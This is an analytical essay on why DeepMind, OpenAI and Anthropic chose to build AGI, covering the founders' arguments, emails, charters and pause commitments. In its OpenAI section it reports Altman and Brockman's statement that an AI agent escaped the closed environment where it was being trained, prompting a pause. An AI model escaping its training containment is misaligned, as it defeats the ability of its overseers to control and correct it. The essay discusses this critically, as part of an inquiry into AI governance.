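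Someone who believes this argument has a reason to build AGI even if nobody else ever would, and therefore has to show that the benefits are worth the danger. People who argue from inevitability avoid having to show this by treating the danger as coming anyway. If everybody else stopped, a founder who builds only because others will should stop too, while one who builds for the benefits should want to carry on, though perhaps more slowly.

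Hassabis also wanted to be first. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, Knowles's (2026) review of Mallaby's book, puts that hope near the centre of the story. The hope could come from a judgement about safety, but ambition would explain it just as well. *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a tension in Mallaby's portrait. Hassabis sees himself as a pure scientist who values knowledge for its own sake, but he also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the boy commander in a science fiction novel who plays a pivotal part in a conflict between two intelligent species. Someone who wants the pivotal part has more reason than a pure scientist to care who makes the discovery, and will tend to find the first-builder premise convincing.

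The record is thinnest for Suleyman. His main account of his thinking is *The Coming Wave*, published in 2023 after he left Google, which argues that powerful technologies almost always spread and that societies must nonetheless find a way to contain them. This is closer to an inevitability argument than anything Hassabis said about 2010, but Suleyman wrote it thirteen years after the founding, so it is weak evidence of what he thought at the time.

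The founders seem to have been open about the danger inside the company. Legg told TIME that he used to talk to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it could pose. Many people found the subject "completely bonkers", and he wanted to see how applicants reacted because he was looking for people who were comfortable thinking far beyond the state of the art. An applicant could pass this test by being excited about AGI, without being cautious about it.

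### A lead to spend at the end

According to later accounts, the founders planned for DeepMind to move quickly at first and build a lead large enough to let it slow down when AGI was near. A small team, isolated from outside pressure, would then carry out the last stage. Hassabis has spoken in interviews of a grey zone before AGI in which he would stop pushing for performance and invite leading scientists and mathematicians to help examine the system.

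Teller wanted the lead because of what the hydrogen bomb could do, whereas Hassabis wanted one because it would provide time. Its value therefore depended on how much time it provided and whether anyone would use it. The plan could fail if the lead was too short, if the team didn't recognise the grey zone (AGI has no agreed test), or if the people paying for the work refused to let the leader wait.

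DeepMind's need to raise money to extend its lead also put that lead at risk. The company attracted researchers and investors by showing what its systems could do, first at Atari video games and later at the board game Go, and it published much of the research behind them. Competitors could see from each success that the approach worked.

The plan resembles wartime Los Alamos, where an isolated group of scientists hurried to build a bomb before Germany did. Mallaby's publisher, Penguin, describes Hassabis as "haunted by the memory of Robert Oppenheimer". Los Alamos is a discouraging precedent for slowing down at the end, because the laboratory kept working at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its bomb in July.

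### The conditions of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The sale gave the founders more money and computing power than investors had offered them, and they asked for safeguards as part of the deal. Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy a year later that the agreement also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. Futurism pointed out that if Hassabis built AGI, the safeguards could keep it in his team's hands instead of letting it become just another Google technology.

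Under the better-hands premise, the founders were now protecting AGI from their own owner as well as from competitors. They negotiated when their bargaining position was strongest, while Google wanted the company but did not yet own or fund it.

Google never published the names of the ethics board's members. By later accounts the board met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Three months earlier, Altman had suggested to Musk that someone other than Google should get to AGI first, and in December the two men announced OpenAI. Google had good reason to distrust outsiders after Musk, a board member, helped found a rival AGI project, but that did not justify having no board at all.

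The founders then tried to change who owned or controlled the company. When Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015, they hoped DeepMind could become a largely independent part of it. Suleyman writes in *The Coming Wave* that they wanted a "global interest company" with independent trustees and a legal duty to serve a social purpose. In one version, DeepMind, Alphabet and independent outsiders would each have had three board seats. The outsiders would in effect have decided any dispute between DeepMind and Alphabet over how to use AGI or when to slow down.

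Alphabet had little reason to agree to more autonomy for DeepMind, because it would have gone on paying for a technology it could not control. The laboratory was losing more than £400 million a year by 2018, and in 2019 Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without the autonomy DeepMind wanted. In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. He gained many more people and computers, and the laboratory he had tried to separate from Google became central to its effort to compete with OpenAI.

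DeepMind's health care work also lost its independent oversight, this time publicly. In 2016 the company appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals. The panel ended when Google took over the health team, a move announced in 2018. The military condition has also weakened. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons, and Hassabis was one of the two executives who explained the change. They argued that democracies should lead in AI. This applies the first-builder premise to countries, and it gives a company a reason to do the military work that DeepMind's founders had wanted to exclude.

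### Hassabis on pace today

Hassabis now makes a forecast that was largely missing from his account of 2010. He says powerful agentic systems, meaning AI that pursues goals and takes actions on its own, "are going to be built". This claim is much easier to defend than it was in 2010, because several companies are building them, and DeepMind is one reason why. Competition also limits what his caution can achieve, because a developer with rivals at about the same level mostly gives up its place by slowing down unless they do the same, whereas a single leader could have slowed down by itself.

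At Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought so. Fermi had favoured the same kind of conditional restraint in 1949. The answer suggests that Hassabis cares about more than the technology's benefits, since someone who cared only about reaching them would have no reason to wait. But it commits him to little, because nobody has offered him that condition. It would carry more weight if he named the terms on which Google would stop and how others could check that it had.

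His 2026 proposal for a standards body is more practical. Companies could accept common tests without agreeing to stop, and a developer that met them would be less afraid of losing to one that cut corners. But it would replace only part of the original plan. A standards body could require every developer to take certain precautions, while the lead was meant to give time to deal with problems nobody had foreseen, which common tests are least able to address.

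Meanwhile, Hassabis has been competing hard. Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* credits him with having "made OpenAI declare 'code red'". This is praise, but it also describes him giving a rival a reason to hurry. He can argue that Google needs to be near the front to have any influence over the rules. That may well be true, but every other company near the front can argue the same.

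Hassabis also has less direct control over the last stage than the founders expected. In 2026 he moved from chief executive to chair of Google DeepMind and became Chief Scientist of Alphabet, the titles he has in *The Future of AI* (2026). Suleyman had left Google in 2022 and later led AI work at Microsoft. The 2010 plan relied on particular people being able to say "slow down" when the time came. Hassabis may still have great influence at Google, but the decision would now belong to Alphabet's management and board, which the founders had spent years trying to prevent.

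## Why did OpenAI's founders think they had to build AI before Google?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. Its most influential founders were Altman, Musk, the software engineer Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a neural network researcher who left Google to join. In private emails, they argued that AGI would be built anyway, and did so much more fully than in any surviving record of DeepMind's founding. The rival they feared was a company, and they worried at least as much about who would control AGI as about whether anyone could control it.

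Most of these emails became public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024. Some come from the court filings and others from blog posts in which OpenAI defended itself, so both sides helped choose them, and phone calls left no record. But the founders were writing privately to each other, so the emails are probably better evidence of their motives than anything OpenAI has published since.

### "If it's going to happen anyway"

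In the email of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. This is the strongest version of the premise that AI will be built anyway, since "humanity" includes every government. He gave no evidence for it and did not consider whether anyone could slow AI down.

Altman next wrote that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first. He assumed that it matters who builds it first, but did not explain why another builder would be better than Google. Taken literally, he would have preferred any competitor, even a careless one.

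He came closer to giving a reason when he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. The technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", the staff would get start-up-like pay if the project worked, and the project would obey and "aggressively support" all regulation. He argued that his project would be better because of who owned the technology, and did not claim that its researchers would be more skilled at alignment than Google's.

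The email also omits the no-harm premise. Altman could have argued that the project would slow Google down by hiring people who would otherwise work there, and so would not speed up the race. That was a reasonable hope, but Google could hire other people and pay more to keep its staff. By December Altman was raising salaries because he had heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers.

The Manhattan Project was an odd model for a technology that would belong to the world, because it was a secret government programme that built a weapon for one country. Altman was presumably thinking of its concentration of talent. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation".

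### Five people and the good of the world

Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. He wanted the laboratory to build the first general AI, for "individual empowerment", which he called "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be a "first-class requirement". The laboratory would start with seven to ten people, and a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it was not obvious what that meant, a board of five would decide. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

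Altman wanted to distribute the power of AI among individuals, but under his plan a board of five wealthy men would hold that power until then and settle the hardest questions about its use. He may have seen the board as a temporary safeguard, but he did not explain how the five would give up their power or who could overrule them.

He also suggested holding back a letter about regulating AI until the laboratory was under way. He would then publish it with a message that, "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Although someone who runs an AI laboratory may well get a better hearing on regulation, the plan put building ahead of asking for limits.

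By 20 November the proposed board had shrunk to Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. Altman planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wanted the laboratory independent of Y Combinator, and thought it "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company, so Musk was proposing to pair the charity with a business, which OpenAI did more than three years later.

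### The public announcement

Three days before OpenAI's public announcement on 11 December 2015, Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the opening. Both drafts described OpenAI as a nonprofit that would advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". Altman wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that its power should not belong to only a few people. The announcement kept these ideas in slightly different words.

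Neither draft mentions Google or the belief that nobody can stop AI. The founders made the positive part of their case in public and mostly kept their argument about a race private. Brockman had told Musk in November that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and shift the discussion towards "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". He also thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. The founders wanted the announcement to attract researchers, many of whom worked for Google or had friends there, so naming Google as the danger would have been unwise.

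Musk was blunter with the new staff, telling them on the afternoon of the announcement that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin by organizations you know well", but had right on their side. He had earlier pushed to announce a $1 billion commitment, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google's and Facebook's spending. He had promised to cover whatever others did not provide, but eventually gave $38 million.

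### "One mind to rule the world"

Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind. In February 2016 he told Brockman that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if DeepMind won, it would be very bad news "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote to an assistant, in answer to a reporter's question, that people should approach AI with caution and make sure no one company or person controlled its power. He added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

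These fears are mainly about concentrated power. Even a perfectly obedient AGI would not have reassured Musk if it obeyed DeepMind's leaders. Sutskever and Brockman wrote in September 2017 that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that they too were concerned that Hassabis could create one.

The emails contain no evidence that Hassabis wanted to rule the world. At the time, DeepMind's founders were asking Google for independent trustees, partly to keep AGI out of any one company's sole control. Musk had invested in DeepMind and sat on its ethics board, so he may have known things he did not write down, but such a serious claim needs more support than the emails provide. The more modest claim, that Google would have far too much power if it alone had AGI, would be true whatever Hassabis intended.

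In February 2016 Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sensible advice for one company, but if every company follows it, each will hurry because it thinks the others are closer to success than they are.

### Should the science be open?

The founders' first remedy was to spread AI widely. In March 2016, Brockman sent Musk a proposed answer to a fact-checker from the magazine *Wired*, in which he wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". This was an unusual reason to want to be first, because most competitors want to keep their lead. OpenAI would build AI first and then share it, so that nobody could use it to dominate everybody else.

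On 2 January 2016, an acquaintance of Musk, whose name the court filings withhold, objected in an email that open sourcing was no "panacea" that would "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk. The email linked to a post on the blog Slate Star Codex that made this argument in detail.

Musk forwarded it to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied. He took the worry to be about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself too quickly for anyone to react. If that can happen, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever did not dispute this, and wrote that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should share in the benefits of AI once it was built, and that it was "totally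 OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

Sutskever's reply answers the acquaintance's objection, but it gives up the founders' safeguard against concentrated power. They wanted many equal agents to check one another, which is possible only if many people have the technology. If OpenAI stopped sharing just as its work became dangerous, it would hold the kind of lead that Musk feared DeepMind would have, and the public would have to trust it to share the benefits.

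The founders disclosed some of this. In the same answers for *Wired*, Brockman wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He still promised to give away all the benefits. But anyone who joined or supported OpenAI because of its openness would have wanted to know that Sutskever saw openness partly as a way to recruit.

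Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, raised a different problem in January 2018. He wrote that OpenAI had too little money to compete seriously with Google, and that if it kept publishing, it "might in fact be making things worse". Google could copy any advance and use it at a much larger scale, so OpenAI would be helping it "for free". This was a practical reason to doubt the no-harm premise, since the openness meant to keep Google from dominating could put it further ahead.

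### Who would control OpenAI?

In 2017 the founders began planning a for-profit company because they had concluded that progress depended on computing power. Sutskever told Musk in June that the smallest competitive computer cluster was 10 to 100 times larger than before. In July he wrote that OpenAI should "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and that with enough money it had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". These aims were very different from wanting many agents with about the same capabilities.

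The founders also briefly discussed the Chinese government as a rival. That July, Musk sent his colleagues a news story about Beijing's plans for AI and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI stay a nonprofit until the end of 2017, then become a for-profit company for research and hardware, and at some unknown date a government project. The idea seems to have lasted, since Fortune (2023) reported Altman saying that something like OpenAI was supposed to be a government project.

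The negotiations over the company broke down over control. Musk said he should "unequivocally" have initial control, but that this would change quickly as the board grew. Sutskever and Brockman did not believe he would give it up. On 20 September 2017 they told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that it was a bad idea to create one in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had said he did not want that power, but they replied that he had shown during the negotiation how important control was to him.

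This was a much better argument than the one about Hassabis, because they judged the structure rather than the man and applied the same test to their own side. The test is also useful for anyone who relies on the better-hands premise, because a founder's good intentions do little to protect the public once nobody can remove him.

In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, since his reasons had changed. "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" they wrote. They also admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms earlier. The four men probably all meant what they said about humanity, but ambition and money were part of the discussion too, so the inevitability argument alone doesn't explain OpenAI.

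Musk ended the talks that day. In January 2018 he told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he supported Karpathy's suggestion that it attach itself to Tesla and fund its work with Tesla's revenue. He left the board in February.

### The promise to stop and assist

In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

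A builder who only wants AGI to be in good hands should readily accept this promise. Brockman had told Musk in January that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." OpenAI was no longer claiming that it had to be first, only that somebody careful had to be.

The promise's conditions are a problem because OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values, was safety-conscious and was close enough to AGI. It would make these judgements when it had most to lose, and its staff and investors would have strong reasons to find the rival lacking. The promise also works best when one developer is clearly ahead, because if several are about level, each can say that none of the others is leading.

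OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's impact on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. A company can believe this without believing that it must win, but it then has to keep up with its competitors for as long as they keep going, which makes it harder to stop and help one of them.

The promise still formally stands, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell. The Charter was on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with its wording unchanged. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure as a more ordinary business, compared the successive plans and concluded that one of them would have dropped the promise by default. It also concluded that the final arrangement, made in 2025, kept the promise and the rest of the Charter.

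The promise's practical force is more doubtful. On 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI in *Our principles* without mentioning the promise. He expected that OpenAI would at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a weaker commitment than the promise, since a company can collaborate with a rival and still compete with it. Altman did not withdraw the promise, but he committed to being transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles changed, so he should say so if OpenAI no longer intends to keep it.

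### Microsoft's money and Musk's lawsuit

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. In a draft of the announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI said it expected to need many billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. OpenAI also repeated that it would merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors got nothing.

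Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that summer. In 2016, Musk had said he felt "nauseous" about an earlier Microsoft offer of cheap computing in return for OpenAI promoting the company's tools. The new deal was a bigger change. Altman's case against Google had depended on a nonprofit owning the technology for the world. To keep competing, OpenAI gave up part of that advantage and came to rely on a company about as large as Google.

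OpenAI argued in its defence that the nonprofit still had the final say. When Musk complained of a "bait and switch" in October 2022, Altman replied that OpenAI had seen "no alternative" given the capital it needed, and that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. In 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the restructured business and hold a stake worth more than $100 billion.

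Musk's lawsuit brought this history to court. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused Altman and Brockman of turning to moneymaking behind his back. Ruwitch (2026) reported that Musk wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company, and that OpenAI and Microsoft could have owed the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

The trial, in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported that the claim against Microsoft also failed. Because the jury decided the case on timing, nobody ruled on what the founders had promised, whether their communications had created a charitable trust (a legal duty to use the money for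 the original purpose), or whether OpenAI had broken the promise.

Press accounts of the trial focus more on character than on reasons. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the trial shed light on the "flaws and outsize ambitions" of the few billionaires steering AI. The 2017 emails support that description, and they also weaken Musk's complaint. He had himself suggested a company alongside the nonprofit, tried to control one and then wanted to tie OpenAI to Tesla. He could still fairly object that he had not agreed to this particular company. The emails were the case's most valuable evidence about the founders' motives, and they came out well before the trial.

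OpenAI's account of its founding has become milder than Altman's first email. In a letter defending its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was founded on the recognition that AGI could bring tremendous benefits along with risks, and that the founders chose a public charity as the most effective way to pursue their mission. That account is accurate but leaves out Google.

### Technology that happens because it is possible

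Altman has often compared his work with the atomic bomb. At a 2019 dinner with a *New York Times* reporter, described in *The ChatGPT King Isn't Worried, but He Knows You Might Be* (Metz, 2023), he likened OpenAI to the Manhattan Project, as he had in his first email to Musk. He also paraphrased Oppenheimer, saying that "Technology happens because it is possible" (Fox Business, *Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare*).

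The words are Altman's, although Oppenheimer said something similar. In November 1945 he told scientists at Los Alamos that people who believe in finding out how the world works could not have stopped such work. But in October 1949 he chaired the committee that advised against developing the hydrogen bomb, even though it thought the bomb would probably work. The United States built it because a president decided to and Congress paid for it. Oppenheimer is therefore a poor authority for the view that a technology will be built simply because it is possible.

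OpenAI's own history also counts against the forecast that AGI will be built anyway. Its founders spent years arguing that they could not build AGI without billions of dollars, and Altman changed the company's structure to get them. If investors and governments had refused, AGI would still have been possible, but it would have come later. The forecast may be right because so many people want the technology and can pay for it, but those people could in principle choose differently.

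Altman again compared advanced AI with the atomic bomb on a podcast in 2025, then offered the transistor as a less dramatic example, according to Benzinga's *Sam Altman Compares OpenAI To The Manhattan Project*. The difference matters for OpenAI's plans because transistors spread to nearly every household, which is roughly what he wanted for AI in 2015, while governments have tried hard to keep atomic bombs from spreading.

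### From "cannot" to "should not"

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman wrote in an essay published by OpenAI that because the upside of AGI was so great, it was not "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". This restated the forecast but added that stopping would be undesirable, in which case it hardly matters whether stopping is possible. Altman was now arguing, as Hassabis had in 2010, that AGI is worth building for its benefits. The word "forever" makes the claim easier to defend, since few people propose a permanent halt and a pause of several years would be consistent with it.

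OpenAI gave its reasons for the forecast in May 2023, in *Open AI’s Statement on the Governance of Superintelligence*. The company said that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits were tremendous, the cost of building it fell every year, the number of builders was growing rapidly and it was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". It added that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work.

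This is a better argument than the bare "almost definitely not" of 2015, because readers can check its parts. Falling costs and more builders make a halt harder to enforce. But OpenAI had done a lot to attract those builders, since ChatGPT showed investors and competitors what was possible. The passage also only addresses stopping altogether, and OpenAI's critics could ask it to slow down without asking for a complete halt.

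### Asking everyone to slow down

In a 2026 post on its plans, OpenAI itself supported an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". In early September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quoted the view that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one takes in the stakes. Altman then told *Fortune* that a 10% risk of catastrophe was not acceptable, and that he did not think developers could push capabilities much further without more progress on monitoring and alignment (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Asked why he did not meet the heads of the rival companies to make a plan, he said, "I think that will happen."

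On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further, writing that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should make the same commitment (reported in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman also wrote that an AI agent had escaped the closed environment where it was being trained, and that in September OpenAI had responded by pausing work on its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost".

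That pause is the best evidence that they mean it, because OpenAI acted before anyone else had agreed to. The rest of their restraint is conditional. In the same post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". In 2015 Altman had wanted a nonprofit to hold the technology for everyone. His principles of April 2026 relied on putting AI in as many hands as possible, and The Decoder noticed that they did not offer a range of competing providers as an alternative to control by a few companies. OpenAI could remain a central supplier under that plan. The November post with Brockman does count competition among the things that help prevent a concentration of power.

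If the laboratories can agree to limits, then "almost definitely not" was too strong, at least for the most dangerous systems. But Altman and Brockman did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. In 2023 OpenAI treated the difficulty of enforcement as a reason to keep building. It now needs a way to enforce a limit and has not yet suggested one.

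## Why does Anthropic build the systems it warns about?

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Their leader, Dario Amodei, had trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up the search for new treatments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he soon saw the dangers too and faced "the basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided that the size of the danger depended on how people built AI and how societies governed it, so a careful company could lower the risk from everyone's AI, including its rivals'.

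In 2015 Altman wanted somebody other than Google to reach AGI first. Anthropic's original argument depended less on who won. Its founders held that researchers needed powerful AI to study in order to learn how to make it safe, and a company can do that research even if it is second or third in the race.

### Why safety research needed large models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) sets out the argument at length, starting with a forecast about computing. The computation that went into the largest AI models had been growing about tenfold a year. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders had worked out scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Training a frontier model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending could grow a great deal. Anthropic concluded that AI might match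 or exceed people at most intellectual tasks within a decade, though it allowed that progress might slow or halt.

This is a prediction about what will happen if people keep spending, and it doesn't explain why they must. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". That is good advice for people who can't influence the outcome, but Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that did much to convince others that scaling worked, so they were partly anticipating the results of their own work.

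Anthropic gave several reasons why safety research needed large models. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how well each method works as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, experiments on small ones are unlikely to prove it. Anthropic concluded that the work needed an institution that could "both work with large models and prioritize safety".

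This case relies on the better-hands premise, here meaning skill and interest in alignment. It hardly relies on the first-builder premise, because a laboratory a few months behind the leader could study nearly the same dangers.

It is less clear that the researchers had to build the models themselves. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and Anthropic has begun to do so. People with that access can study the most capable systems without training any. But they need a company's permission, which few researchers could have counted on in 2023, and they usually can't require the company to train a model differently to see what happens.

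Anthropic admitted that its safety research could hasten the release of dangerous AI, which it wanted to avoid. But it argued that if it was too cautious, the researchers who cared most about safety would only ever work on systems far behind the frontier. It called the choice "a balancing act". This was an improvement on Altman's first email to Musk, which had left out the no-harm premise, but Anthropic did not estimate how much its work might speed up the field.

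How Anthropic handled its first model is better evidence that it took the risk of speeding up AI development seriously. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. It began to release Claude once the best public systems had narrowed the gap. By waiting, Anthropic probably gave up a chance to start the commercial rush that ChatGPT started instead. However, this kind of restraint lasts only until a rival releases a comparable system.

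### Sounding the alarm

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be. It described three scenarios and planned to gather evidence about which was true. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are mostly enough, and the main dangers are misuse and economic disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic expected its own research to matter most in this case. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic's job would then be to show that safety techniques could not prevent disaster and to "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI.

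Anthropic thus named a circumstance in which it would want the whole enterprise to end. But it also warned that this circumstance might be hard to recognise, because the worst scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems existed. It therefore said it should always assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise, though the people who make that judgement work for a company that sells the systems.

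Anthropic's 2023 plan for the worst case also assumed that governments and companies could act together to stop AI development once the evidence was good enough. The plan therefore relied on a weaker forecast than Altman's. He had written that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and if that is true, sounding an alarm would change nothing.

### A calculated bet

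Anthropic makes the inevitability argument most directly in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), a document addressed mainly to its own model and used in training. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. It also admits that Anthropic is in a "peculiar position", because the company believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and is developing it anyway. It calls this "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier "than to cede that ground to developers less focused on safety".

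The passage contains both the forecast and the better-hands premise, though the word "if" leaves the forecast open. It cites the 2023 essay for support, but that essay argued mainly from trends in computing and the needs of research, and did not try to show that others would carry on whatever Anthropic did. "Regardless" could also mean only that Anthropic cannot stop powerful AI by itself. In that case the bet looks very different, because Anthropic could work to get everyone to stop together.

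Near the end, Askell and colleagues write that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, but that Anthropic takes "full responsibility for our actions regardless". They give competition as the reason for what the company does, but unlike Glover's weapons scientist, they don't excuse the work on the grounds that someone else would do it. They also accept that many good and reasonable people disagree with the strategy.

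Amodei was less guarded in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay he published on 26 January 2026, five days after the date on the constitution. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought it worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that the technology almost emerged by itself from the right data and enough computing power, and that its creation "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor".

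He then argued that if one company did not build it, others would do so "nearly as fast", and that if every company in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop when the technology was so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

The first step is easy to believe, but it limits what Anthropic can achieve by being ahead. If rivals are nearly as fast, any lead is short, and most of the company's good influence has to come from changing what those rivals do. The second step is a prediction about governments, and Amodei seems surer of it than Anthropic has been about AI. In 2023 the company wrote that even the near-term behaviour of AI systems was very difficult to predict. The Chinese government's response to a serious offer, backed by good evidence of a common danger, is hardly easier to predict.

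Amodei thought some delay was possible. He wanted democratic countries to deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, which he thought would slow them by a few years at most. The democracies could "spend" that time on building more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead, while laws and industry standards governed the race among their own companies. Hassabis had hoped to use a lead in much the same way, though he wanted one laboratory to hold it. Amodei had ruled out a voluntary agreement with autocracies, which is a narrower claim than "untenable" suggests. He doubted that even this modest plan would be adopted, because there was so much money to be made.

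### The promise to pause

Anthropic changed its main safety policy a month later because of the same worry about rivals. The first version of this Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

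When it released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) explained the purpose of the promise. The company had hoped the promise would push its own staff to build safeguards in time and encourage other developers to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that each threshold would help create agreement about the danger, and that governments would understand the problem and help by the time the hardest safeguards became necessary.

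The first hope largely came true, since Anthropic introduced its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. The hope for agreement did not come true. Anthropic's models began passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before it ended. Meanwhile governments moved slowly, and American politics turned towards competitiveness and growth.

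This is discouraging for the plan to sound an alarm. If Anthropic's staff could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold the company itself had defined, they would find it much harder to convince the world that safe AI was impossible.

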